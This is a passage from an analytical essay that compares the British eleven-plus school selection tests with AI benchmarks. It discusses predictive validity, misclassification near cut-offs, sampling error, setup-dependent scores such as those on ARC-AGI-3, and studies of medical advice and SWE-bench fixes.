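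Including more languages doesn't automatically solve the problem. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) counted 219 languages across 51 benchmarks, but found that most languages with few digital resources had little beyond tests of translation and classification. Many testers translate English benchmarks. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that results from translated tests agree less well with local people's judgments (0.47) than results from locally written tests (0.68).

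People who share a language can be badly served too. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to talk to two unnamed models at once and say which was better. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, about twice the difference for ethnic or political groups. Americans aged 18 to 34 put Mistral's Magistral Medium first, while those aged 55 and over put it fifth. An American company that serves pensioners but chooses a model by younger people's votes would miss the one its customers like best.

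## Do the scores capture enough of what matters?

A narrow test can still be useful. An arithmetic test covers very little of what a child can do, but it will predict school results well if children who are good at arithmetic are usually good at other schoolwork. Young's claim that the measure is narrow therefore depends partly on how well scores predict later performance and partly on which kinds of performance people choose to predict.

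### How well the eleven-plus predicted school results

The year before Young's book came out, the British Psychological Society (1957) published a survey of secondary school selection, edited by P. E. Vernon. Its contributors reviewed studies that compared children's eleven-plus marks with their marks or teachers' rankings at secondary school one to five years later. Riggulsford's *A Study of certain aspects of selection for secondary education* (1969) describes many of these studies and quotes the survey's conclusions.

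The psychologists thought different combinations of tests, examinations and teachers' estimates worked about equally well, but they found the intelligence test "so consistently successful that it should not be dispensed with". They wanted to give it a name such as "general educability" instead, because it did not measure purely innate ability. Young's narrator thought the name made no difference.

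At first sight the tests' record looks poor. In 1955 Jack Wrigley put together correlations from eight groups of pupils, including two of his own. These are some of them, as Riggulsford reports them:

| Pupils followed up | Number | Arithmetic test | English test | Intelligence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Riding of Yorkshire | 765 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| County Durham | 234 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
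| Huddersfield, 1941 entry | 128 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Lancashire | 227 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Northern Ireland | 472 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Average of all eight groups | 2,281 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.42 means that test scores account for only about 18% of the variation in later results. But these figures understate how well the tests worked, because they cover only pupils who had already won places. Pupils chosen for their high scores differ little in those scores, as do the AI models on a bank's shortlist, so effort, health and home life explain more of the variation in the pupils' later results.

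Statisticians can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a test correlates at $r$ with later results among all children, and the admitted children's scores are spread only $k$ times as widely as everyone's. The correlation among the admitted children is then

$$r_{\text{admitted}} = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}.$$

If a school takes the top fifth of a bell-shaped distribution, $k$ is about 0.47. A test that correlates at 0.70 with results in the whole age group will then correlate at only 0.42 among the pupils admitted, which is also the average for intelligence tests in the table. The exact match is a coincidence, because authorities admitted different shares of children and combined several marks to choose them. But the example shows that a weak correlation inside a grammar school is compatible with a fairly strong one in the whole age group.

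Yates and Pidgeon followed about 1,200 children who took the Twickenham entrance examination in 1951. The verbal reasoning test correlated at 0.70 with pupils' performance in the third year of secondary school, measured relative to others of the same sex in their school, and at 0.88 after correction for selection. Primary heads' rankings of the children, which the researchers used test scores to put on a common scale, did slightly better, at 0.75 before correction and 0.89 after. This lends some support to the Norwood committee's plan to put primary teachers' judgement first and use tests as a supplement.

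Such comparisons can mislead, as F. Sandon pointed out in 1936. A measure that played no part in selection looks better than it should, because the admitted pupils still differ widely on it. In Plymouth, primary teachers' estimates correlated at 0.835 with results after one year of grammar school, and the intelligence test at 0.826. The authority had not used the estimates to choose the pupils, so their slightly higher correlation means very little. A company that shortlists four AI models by their place on an index could misjudge the index in the same way. Even if the index fails to predict which of the four does best and another test succeeds, the index may still have been the right way to draw up the shortlist.

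The corrected correlations also need some caution, because they depend on the assumption that scores and results would have been related in the same way among the rejected children. Nobody could check this directly, since those children went to schools with a different curriculum. Some of the high figures are partly artificial. In a Scottish study of 3,229 children, William McClelland found a correlation of 0.80 between secondary school marks and a combination of an intelligence test, an examination and teachers' estimates. But to make marks from different schools comparable, he had scaled them using the pupils' entrance marks. This automatically gave higher secondary school marks to schools whose pupils had done well in the entrance examination.

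The few studies of secondary moderns suggest that the tests predicted children's performance there too. In three such schools in Darlington, intelligence scores correlated at 0.71 with the heads' assessments two years later. W. G. Emmett followed 939 children into thirteen secondary moderns and found that their combined English and arithmetic scores correlated at about 0.85 with the heads' assessments, even though those assessments included handicrafts, art and physical education.

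The true figure for all eleven-year-olds together was probably between 0.7 and 0.9, which is high for any forecast of a child's progress over several years. The eleven-plus was therefore a much better forecast of schoolwork than its popular reputation suggests.

Nearly all the follow-up studies measured success by examination marks or head teachers' rankings of their pupils, both of which are fairly close to what the eleven-plus measured. So even a correlation of 0.9 with School Certificate marks doesn't show that the test captured kindliness and courage, which Young's Chelsea group also wanted people to judge one another by.

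Today's eleven-plus tests have less evidence behind them than those of the 1950s. Brown and Fong (2019), in *How valid are 11-plus tests?*, report that the publishers make no validation studies available. They compared results for 194 children from one primary school in Kent, the largest area of England that still selects. Total scores on the county's eleven-plus shared nearly 80% of their variation with total scores on the national tests that all children take at the end of primary school, so the eleven-plus may add little to what schools already know. Brown and Fong had no secondary school results, and left to later research whether the eleven-plus predicts them.

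### What good teachers change besides test scores

In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2018) studied teachers' effects on their pupils to look for important outcomes that tests leave out. If test scores captured everything valuable that children gain at school, the teachers who raised scores most would also do the most for their pupils' later lives.

Jackson took two measures from the records of American pupils in ninth grade, when most are fourteen or fifteen. One was the average of their mathematics and English test scores (Jackson, 2019). The other was an index of behaviour, based on absences, suspensions, course grades and whether the pupil repeated the year. Jackson estimated how much each teacher changed each measure. He then checked which effect better predicted pupils' outcomes by the end of high school, including graduating on time, average grades at graduation, taking the SAT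 (a college admission test) and planning to go to a four-year college.

Teachers' effects on test scores and on behaviour were only weakly related, so many teachers who improved one did not improve the other. According to Education Next's *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, a teacher's effect on behaviour was ten times more predictive of pupils' later success in high school than the teacher's effect on test scores. Jackson (2016), an earlier version of the research paper, reports that adding the behaviour measures to the test scores more than doubled the share of the variation in teachers' long-term effects that could be predicted.

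The figure of ten compares the effects of teachers. It doesn't mean that a child's attendance record predicts success ten times better than the child's test score. Part of the behaviour index's advantage may also come from overlap between the measures, because course grades are part of the index and also determine a pupil's average grade at graduation.

*The Effects of Teacher Quality* links North Carolina school records to arrest and court records, which helps with this second worry because arrests don't depend on grading. Teachers' effects on test scores were related to whether their pupils later went to college, but not to whether those pupils were later arrested. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance did reduce later arrests. Test scores therefore seem to predict academic outcomes reasonably well, but not some other outcomes that matter at least as much. This is fairly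 direct evidence for Young's claim about schools.

### How benchmark makers justify their tests

Branford and Kraft cite *Measuring what Matters*, in which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) review 445 benchmarks. The reviewers began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept those whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model removed clearly irrelevant papers, and 29 experts read the rest. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded from the results.

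Branford and Kraft pick out contested definitions and missing evidence of validity. Apart from those problems, the figures on realism are the most worrying for someone choosing a model. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or reported the uncertainty in their results, so readers of the others couldn't easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

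Benchmarks that use convenient questions can also have gaps that are easy to overlook. Benchmark makers often borrow from human examinations such as AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A language model could do well on these questions and still make mistakes with the larger numbers in a company's accounts.

A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, so we can't infer from these percentages how many benchmarks fail. The percentages are also approximate, because when two experts read each of 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it predates most current tests of long tasks with tools.

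Bean and colleagues didn't object to narrow benchmarks in themselves. They judged GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. They were less satisfied with it as a measure of general logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. GSM8K's narrowness isn't a problem for a customer who needs a model for school mathematics.

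### Why a high-scoring model may disappoint

A model with a good score can do badly in practice for three main reasons. The benchmark may omit a skill the work requires. The user may fail to get the model to use a skill it has. Or the model may do its part well while something else in the workplace limits the result, such as the time colleagues need to check its work.

A customer who expected a benchmark score to forecast results will be disappointed if the test omits a skill the work requires, the model's instructions are inadequate, or the work is poorly organised. Only the omitted skill makes the benchmark too narrow as a measure of the model, and the remedy is a better test. The other two problems require better instructions and a different way of organising the work, respectively.

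### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 1,298 adults in Britain, run between August and October 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Each participant read one or two scenarios, listed the conditions that might be responsible, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

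The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model succeeded at the tasks alone and how often it mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
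| Chose the right course of action, working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of final answers and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, and the researchers detected no difference between the groups in their choice of action.

Most of the loss occurred in two places. Participants often left out important symptoms. In a sample of thirty conversations, sixteen began with incomplete information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also had trouble recognising good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate. Sometimes the model was plainly at fault. Two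 people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The users' incomplete messages were partly a failure by the models to ask for more information. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask. A written examination question supplies all the relevant facts, so a benchmark made of such questions doesn't test whether a model would have asked for them.

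The researchers tested this more directly with 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores on a scenario's questions were largely unrelated to how well participants handled that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

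Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models playing patients, a cheaper method that some benchmarks use. The models chose the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, better than the real people did. Their results also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

This is strong evidence that an exam score can overstate how much a model will help the public. It is much weaker evidence about rankings, because a trial with three models can't show whether people do better with higher-scoring ones. The three models are also old now, and the participants were only pretending to be ill.

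In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public it had developed alongside its own medical benchmark, HealthBench. The following month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that the service had understated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That test required answers in a fixed format and suppressed clarifying questions. Other researchers tested five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with messages written as a patient might write them than under examination conditions. The test setup can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. Researchers wrote the messages in both cases, so these results don't show what real patients would have left out or how they would have used the advice.

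### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Automated tests check each fix that a model writes. In a real project, a proposed change to the code, called a pull request or PR, also has to be accepted by a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code. The evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers to judge models' fixes. Its report, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), found that maintainers would not accept many of the fixes that passed the tests.

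Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Most of these fixes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, without being told who or what had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows that maintainer review is a fairly unreliable standard. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

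Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't properly solve the original problem. The automated tests had missed all these faults, so the benchmark omits skills that maintainers care about. It can also give similar scores to models whose code differs in quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 sampled problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found the quality of GPT-5's code substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

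Part of the gap probably exists because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems with style and conventions, and warns against treating the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. A useful next experiment would be to give the models the project's rules and a round of comments, then measure how much of the gap remains.

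OpenAI points out that automated tests can also reject working solutions, because programmers often write the tests to check one particular change. METR's maintainers looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid fixes for only one problem. In this sample, at least, the tests' errors mostly raised the models' scores.

METR also found that acceptance by maintainers had risen 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this difference largely disappeared when it counted only the leading model at each date. An earlier METR comparison covered only eighteen tasks and one model, and its tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later one, so the two results can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, and the 24-point figure describes an earlier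 generation.

### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on their use of AI tools. They compared similar developers before and after the developers adopted a tool. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The total effect reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

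Much less of this reached the public. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, summarises the result as 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total app use.

They attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, and estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is low when more of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other. A simple formula for output $Y$ from AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$, giving both equal weight, is

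$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

They estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3. If $A$ and $H$ both start at 1 and AI effort then rises by 180%, output rises by only about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26% unless people also did more. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows how a large gain in one part of a job can produce a much smaller gain in the final result.

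A coding benchmark can be valid without predicting how much software a company will release. Even if the benchmark measured coding ability perfectly, a company might release little more software because its staff had no time to decide what to build, review the code or talk to customers.

But a shortage of human effort changes which abilities are worth paying for. If reviewers' time is the limiting factor, a model whose code is easy to check may help more than one that solves slightly more problems. METR's maintainers found that passing the automated tests was a poor guide to how easy code was to check.

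## How often does a score pick the wrong candidate?

The follow-up studies suggest that eleven-plus marks correlated with later schoolwork at between 0.7 and 0.9. Those correlations are high for a forecast about children, but an authority that has to divide children at a single mark can still misplace a surprising number of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a local authority tests 1,000 children for 200 grammar school places. That share is realistic for the 1950s. Hansard's *Grant-aided grammar school pupils* reports that 21.1% of 13-year-olds in England and Wales were in grammar schools or grammar streams in January 1954, and 20.3% two years later. Suppose also that test scores and later merit both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9. Later merit is whatever the authority hopes to predict, such as examination results at sixteen.

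The authority admits the 200 children with the highest scores. With hindsight, it should have admitted the 200 with the highest later merit. To find how far the two lists overlap, measure a child's score $X$ and later merit $Y$ in standard deviations from the average. The top fifth on either measure begins at $c = 0.84$, so a child wins a place wrongly if $X$ is above 0.84 and $Y$ is below it. For a correlation of 0.9,

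$$P(X > c,\; Y < c) \approx 0.05.$$

The lists therefore have only 150 names in common. Fifty children, or 5% of the total, get a place they should not have had, so a quarter of the places go to the wrong child. Each wrongly admitted child takes a place from one who should have had it, so another fifty children miss out.

| Correlation between score and later merit | Wrongly admitted, per 1,000 children | Wrongly refused, per 1,000 children | Places that go to the wrong child |
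|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 160 | 160 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 87 | 87 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 35 | 35 | 18% |

At a correlation of 0.7, nearly half the places go to the wrong child. The test still places 83% of children correctly overall, but a lottery would place 68% correctly, because most children belong in the larger group. Improving the correlation from 0.9 to 0.95 would be very hard, and more than one place in six would still go to the wrong child.

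Most of the mistakes involve children near the cut-off. If test scores have a correlation of 0.9 with later merit, a child exactly at the cut-off has about a 42% chance of belonging in the top fifth on later merit. For a child one standard deviation lower, or 15 IQ points, the chance is only about 1%. With a correlation of 0.7, that child's chance rises to 9%, so a weaker test also makes more mistakes about children far from the cut-off. This supports the Spens committee's plan to use the test only for clear cases and decide the middle group on other evidence.

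The example treats merit as one quantity and assumes somebody can later measure it perfectly. If the authority also cared about courage or kindliness, the correlation would be lower and more of its choices would look wrong.

### Estimates for the real tests

Alfred Yates and D. A. Pidgeon wrote *Admission to grammar schools* (1957), the National Foundation for Educational Research's third interim report on how authorities allocated children. In their Twickenham follow-up, verbal reasoning scores correlated at 0.88 with performance in the third year of secondary school, after correction for selection, which is a realistic value for the example. With places for 20% of children, it implies that about 5.5% of all children were wrongly admitted and 5.5% wrongly refused, so 11% were in the wrong school. This error rate is probably close to the lowest the system could achieve, because the correlation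 came from a single well-run test in one area.

Northern Ireland kept its transfer test long after most of England had dropped the eleven-plus. In *Testing the Test*, Gardner and Cowan (2000) examined the 1998/99 papers using scripts from children in 52 primary schools who had sat them for practice. The main sample was 926 children who had taken both papers that counted. The government's education department kept children's scores secret, and schools and parents learned only a grade, which ran from A through B1, B2, C1 and C2 to D.

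The test papers were reliable by the usual standard, at about 0.90, but the scores were so bunched that the boundaries between all six grades fell within 18 of the 150 marks. Gardner and Cowan put the standard error of a child's combined mark, the typical distance between that mark and the child's true level, at 4.75. Each of the four middle grades was therefore about one standard error wide. Gardner and Cowan concluded that a child's true mark could be up to ten marks above or below the mark received, and the true grade up to three grades away.

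In one example, Gary scores 113 and gets a C1, and Siobhan scores 124 and gets an A. Gary's true mark lies between 103 and 123 with 95% confidence, and Siobhan's between 114 and 134. The overlap makes the grades look more arbitrary than they are, because the order is wrong only if chance favoured Siobhan by more than her 11-mark lead. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $4.75 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 6.7 marks, and a lead of 11 means Siobhan's true mark is higher about 95% of the time.

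The best-known figure from this work also needs caution. Gardner and Cowan (2005), in *The fallibility of high stakes '11-plus' testing in Northern Ireland*, warn that the system could misclassify up to two-thirds of candidates by as many as three grades. That figure covers everyone whose mark was close enough to a boundary for an error to be possible, including children ten marks above the A boundary, who had only about a 2% chance of truly belonging below it. For a child one mark above, the chance was about 40%. The share of children who got the wrong grade must therefore have been well below two-thirds.

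Anne Sutherland's 1990 review of the tests used in Northern Ireland since 1947, which Gardner and Cowan cite, is a better source for how many candidates were actually misplaced. She found evidence that between one in seven and one in five (14% to 20%) had ended up in the wrong kind of school. This is more than the 11% implied by Twickenham, but Northern Ireland also had grammar school places for a larger share of its candidates. If an authority admits 35% instead of 20%, the example gives total errors of 13% at a correlation of 0.9 and 23% at 0.7. Sutherland's range falls between these two figures, so the Northern Irish tests may have predicted about as well as the English ones.

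A second sitting reduces the part of the error that comes from chance. FFT Education Datalab's *What does North Yorkshire tell us about how reliable the 11-plus is* (2017) reports that two grammar schools there, Ermysted's and Ripon, tested children in two parts a week apart and counted their best scores. In the standard theory, averaging two equivalent papers that each have a reliability of 0.81 gives a score with a reliability of 0.90. Taking the better score instead of the average favours a child whose marks vary widely over an equally able child who is consistent. Children in Northern Ireland had two papers but only one attempt, with a supplementary paper for those who missed one through illness.

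Even the way an authority adds up marks can change the order of candidates. Gardner and Cowan describe three candidates who each had 119 marks out of 150. After adjustments for age and the weighting of mathematics, English and science, the one with the lowest science mark finished three points behind the other two. When they gave all three the same birthday and standardised their marks in the same way, that candidate finished two points ahead.

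### Errors that a better test would not have prevented

The supply of grammar places varied by area, so a child's chances depended partly on where they lived. In January 1954, 18.7% of Buckinghamshire's 13-year-olds were in grammar schools, against 21.1% in England and Wales, although the national figure also counted grammar streams in mixed schools. To match the national share, the county would have had to admit another 24 children in every 1,000, about half the number that a test with a correlation of 0.9 would wrongly refuse. By 1956 the gap had shrunk to seven per 1,000.

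Larger gaps between areas in the supply of places would affect more children than the test's errors do. Suppose two authorities have similar children, but one has places for 15% of them and the other for 30%. Even a perfect test would refuse children with IQs between about 108 and 115 in the first area and admit them in the second. These children make up 15% of the age group, three times as many as the test in the worked example wrongly refuses. Schools may also set different pass marks because their local children differ. FFT Education Datalab points out that Ermysted's and Ripon did so for this reason, so a score could be high enough for one school and too low for the other.

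The Spens and Norwood committees had both expected schools to correct mistakes by reviewing children at thirteen, but few children moved, so transfers could correct only a small part of the error. In the example, at a correlation of 0.9, fifty of the 800 children in secondary moderns (about 6%) were wrongly refused a grammar school place. Grammar schools were full, so admitting these children would have meant sending away fifty of the 200 already there. Parents would have fought this, and the grammar school's head had no reason to propose it. A child who moved up would also have had to catch up on two years of a different curriculum.

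### Chance in a benchmark score

An AI benchmark samples from the questions its makers could have asked, so part of any score is luck. If a model would solve a share $p$ of all such questions and the benchmark contains $n$ independent ones, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 500 questions and a model that solves 80%, this comes to 1.8 percentage points. Halving it would take 2,000 questions.

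A buyer mainly wants to know whether one model is better than another, but chance affects both scores and therefore the difference between them. Suppose model A would solve 80% of all possible questions and model B 78%. If a tester gives each model a separate random set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, and B scores higher in roughly 22% of such comparisons.

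Testers can pick the wrong model less often by giving both models the same questions, because a hard set then lowers both scores. The remaining error depends on how often only one of the two succeeds. If A alone solves 6% of the questions and B alone solves 4%, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.4 points and the wrong model leads only about 8% of the time. To detect a one-point lead with the usual 95% confidence, testers would still need nearly 4,000 questions at that rate of disagreement.

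These figures assume independent questions. Many benchmarks group them, for example by asking ten questions about one document, and a model that misreads the document may get all ten wrong. If results within each group of ten correlate at 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 3.4. A benchmark of 500 questions would then be about as informative as one with 135 independent questions.

A score picks the wrong model more often when several good models compete. If four models have true success rates of 80%, 79%, 78% and 77%, and each is tested on its own random set of 500 questions, the best one finishes first only about 54% of the time. But most mistakes are between near-equals, as with the eleven-plus, so a buyer who takes the top scorer ends up on average with a model only about 0.7 percentage points worse than the best.

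Real rankings show the same pattern. The leading models that swapped places on Recht and colleagues' easier ImageNet retest were ranked close together, and so were Qwen and Gemma in Romanou and colleagues' language tests. Neither result shows how often today's models swap places in general, which would depend on how close the competitors are.

An easy test makes close competitors harder to separate. In Northern Ireland, more than 65% of the children in Gardner and Cowan's sample got over 70% of the first paper right, and a child with 105 of the 150 marks on the two papers could still receive the lowest grade. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On its successor, ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%. The tie therefore reflects ARC-AGI-1's lack of hard questions more than the equality of the models.

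Even a benchmark with no sampling error would sometimes pick the wrong model, because the buyer's work differs from the benchmark's tasks. For two models drawn at random from a large pool, if benchmark scores and success at the buyer's work follow a bell curve and correlate at $\rho$, the higher scorer is the better choice with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

with the angle in radians. This is 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 75% for 0.7. For 0.42, the correlation that was left among pupils who had already won their places, it is only about 64%. A buyer comparing two models from a shortlist may well be in that position, but few benchmark makers have compared their scores with results at real work, so the buyer usually can't tell.

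### The same model in two test setups

A larger benchmark reduces sampling error, but the test setup can cause much bigger differences that extra questions would not remove. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released in November 2026, scored 100% in one setup and, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, 70.3% in the other.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups. In the standard one, every model gets the same simple interface and has to decide which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. In the adapted one, the software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, using features that the developer built for its own models. These are the best scores for four models, in percentages:

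| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

ARC Prize's results list doesn't name the setup behind Fable's 97.7%, but the score is far above the model's standard score and presumably comes from an adapted setup. If so, the choice of setup changes which model ranks first. It also changes how far apart the models appear, since Argon looks much weaker than the others in the standard setup but trails the leader by less than three points in the adapted one.

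Scores also depended on how much reasoning a model could do before it acted, far more in the standard setup than in the adapted one. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest level of effort, 17.5% at a low level, and 35.2% with no reasoning at all. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, including none. The best adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. A composite index can be sensitive to effort too. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting but tied with its main rivals at 62 one setting lower.

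OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the setup preserved its reasoning and compressed long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in a setup that raises its model's score, but ARC Prize's own later runs confirmed that the settings mattered.

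The setup explains only part of the improvement, although the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* suggests it explains all of it (a harness is the software around a model). ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July 2026, before it began reporting adapted runs, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the standard setup two months later. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% exaggerates the improvement by mixing setups, but most of it remains when the setup is held constant.

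ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models on equal terms and the adapted one to see what a model can do with its developer's tools. A company that plans to run several suppliers' models through its own simple software should rely mainly on the standard scores, which rank Fable first. The adapted scores are more informative for a company that will use OpenAI's full service. A buyer who sees a single score without its setup could easily choose the wrong model, and repeating the test with the same setup would not correct the mistake.

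### What a mistake costs

Because most mistakes happen near the cut-off, children wrongly refused a place were usually similar in ability to those wrongly admitted, yet the system gave them very different schooling. Researchers can use this to measure the benefit of a place, since near the cut-off, getting one depended largely on a few marks that chance could have changed.

Clark and Del Bono (2016), in *The Long-Run Effects of Attending an Elite School*, studied people born in the 1950s in one British district that assigned children to schools by a formula. They used the formula to separate the effect of the school from the effect of being the sort of child who gets in. Going to the elite school greatly increased how much education people completed. It had no statistically significant effect on most job outcomes, though it did raise women's income. Women who went there also had markedly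 fewer children. The House of Commons Library's account of borderline children reports the same pattern for education and income, but it probably draws on the same research, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

For some children, a few marks affected how long they studied, what they earned and whether they had a family. But Clark and Del Bono found milder effects on most job outcomes than the rhetoric on either side of the grammar school debate suggests, and recent evidence on school results is milder still. FFT Education Datalab's *The lucky children who just get into grammar schools* (2015) looked at children from just over 500 primary schools in selective areas. It found that those who narrowly got in did not appear to achieve more than classmates who narrowly missed. It warns that causal claims are difficult here, partly because a fifth of grammar school pupils cross a local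 authority boundary to get to school. Modern non-selective schools also enter their pupils for national examinations, unlike the early secondary moderns.

Misplacing a pair of children was unfair to one of them, but it lowered the country's total gain only if the child with more later merit would also have gained more from a grammar school. Studies of borderline children can't show whether that was so. They also can't show what happened to the rarer child whom the test badly underestimated, who had little chance of a transfer and may have lost the most.

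A buyer who picks the second-best of several similar AI models may lose less than one point of performance. The buyer can run its own trial and change models later, so an ordinary mistake in an AI ranking does much less harm than placing a child in the wrong school did. The harm is greater when the benchmark's setup or choice of tasks has badly misled the buyer, especially if the buyer has built other software around the model.

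Mistakes in ranking AI systems can also spread in a way that eleven-plus mistakes could not. Chance affected each child's mark separately, so one child's unlucky result didn't change another's. If ten thousand companies rely on the same leaderboard and it ranks the wrong model first, they may all choose that model.

The most serious errors probably concern dangerous abilities, because a developer may use a low score as a reason to release a model. A tester who judged GPT-5.6 Sol by the official ARC-AGI-3 setup would have missed what the model could do with two settings switched on. A similar underestimate on a test of hacking skill could lead a developer to publish the model's weights, which it can't take back once people have downloaded them.

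## Does selection by score draw too much investment to what is tested?

A test that always picked the right candidate could still do harm by changing what people work on. Young's narrator is proud that high scorers get the money and the best teachers, and AI developers have an obvious reason to spend on the abilities measured in the score tables their customers will see. Investment clearly follows scores, but judging it excessive requires knowing what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

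### Paying for one task out of several

Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. In the usual models, the agent had one task and the principal only had to decide how strongly to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks and let the principal measure only some of them. They begin with an American debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing.

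A small example gives a sense of how much this could cost. Suppose a school has ten units of effort to divide between a tested skill, which gets $m$ units, and an untested one, which gets $u$. The true value of its work is

$$V = \sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}, \qquad m + u = 10.$$

Because of the square roots, each additional unit put into a skill adds less than the one before. The school's public score depends only on $m$. To maximize that score, the school puts all ten units into the tested skill, and the true value is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. An even split gives $2\sqrt{5}$, or 4.47, which is 41% more, although the school looks worse to anyone who reads only the scores. Most of the loss comes from neglecting the other skill entirely. Moving one unit to the other skill raises the value to 4, and moving four more adds less than half a point.

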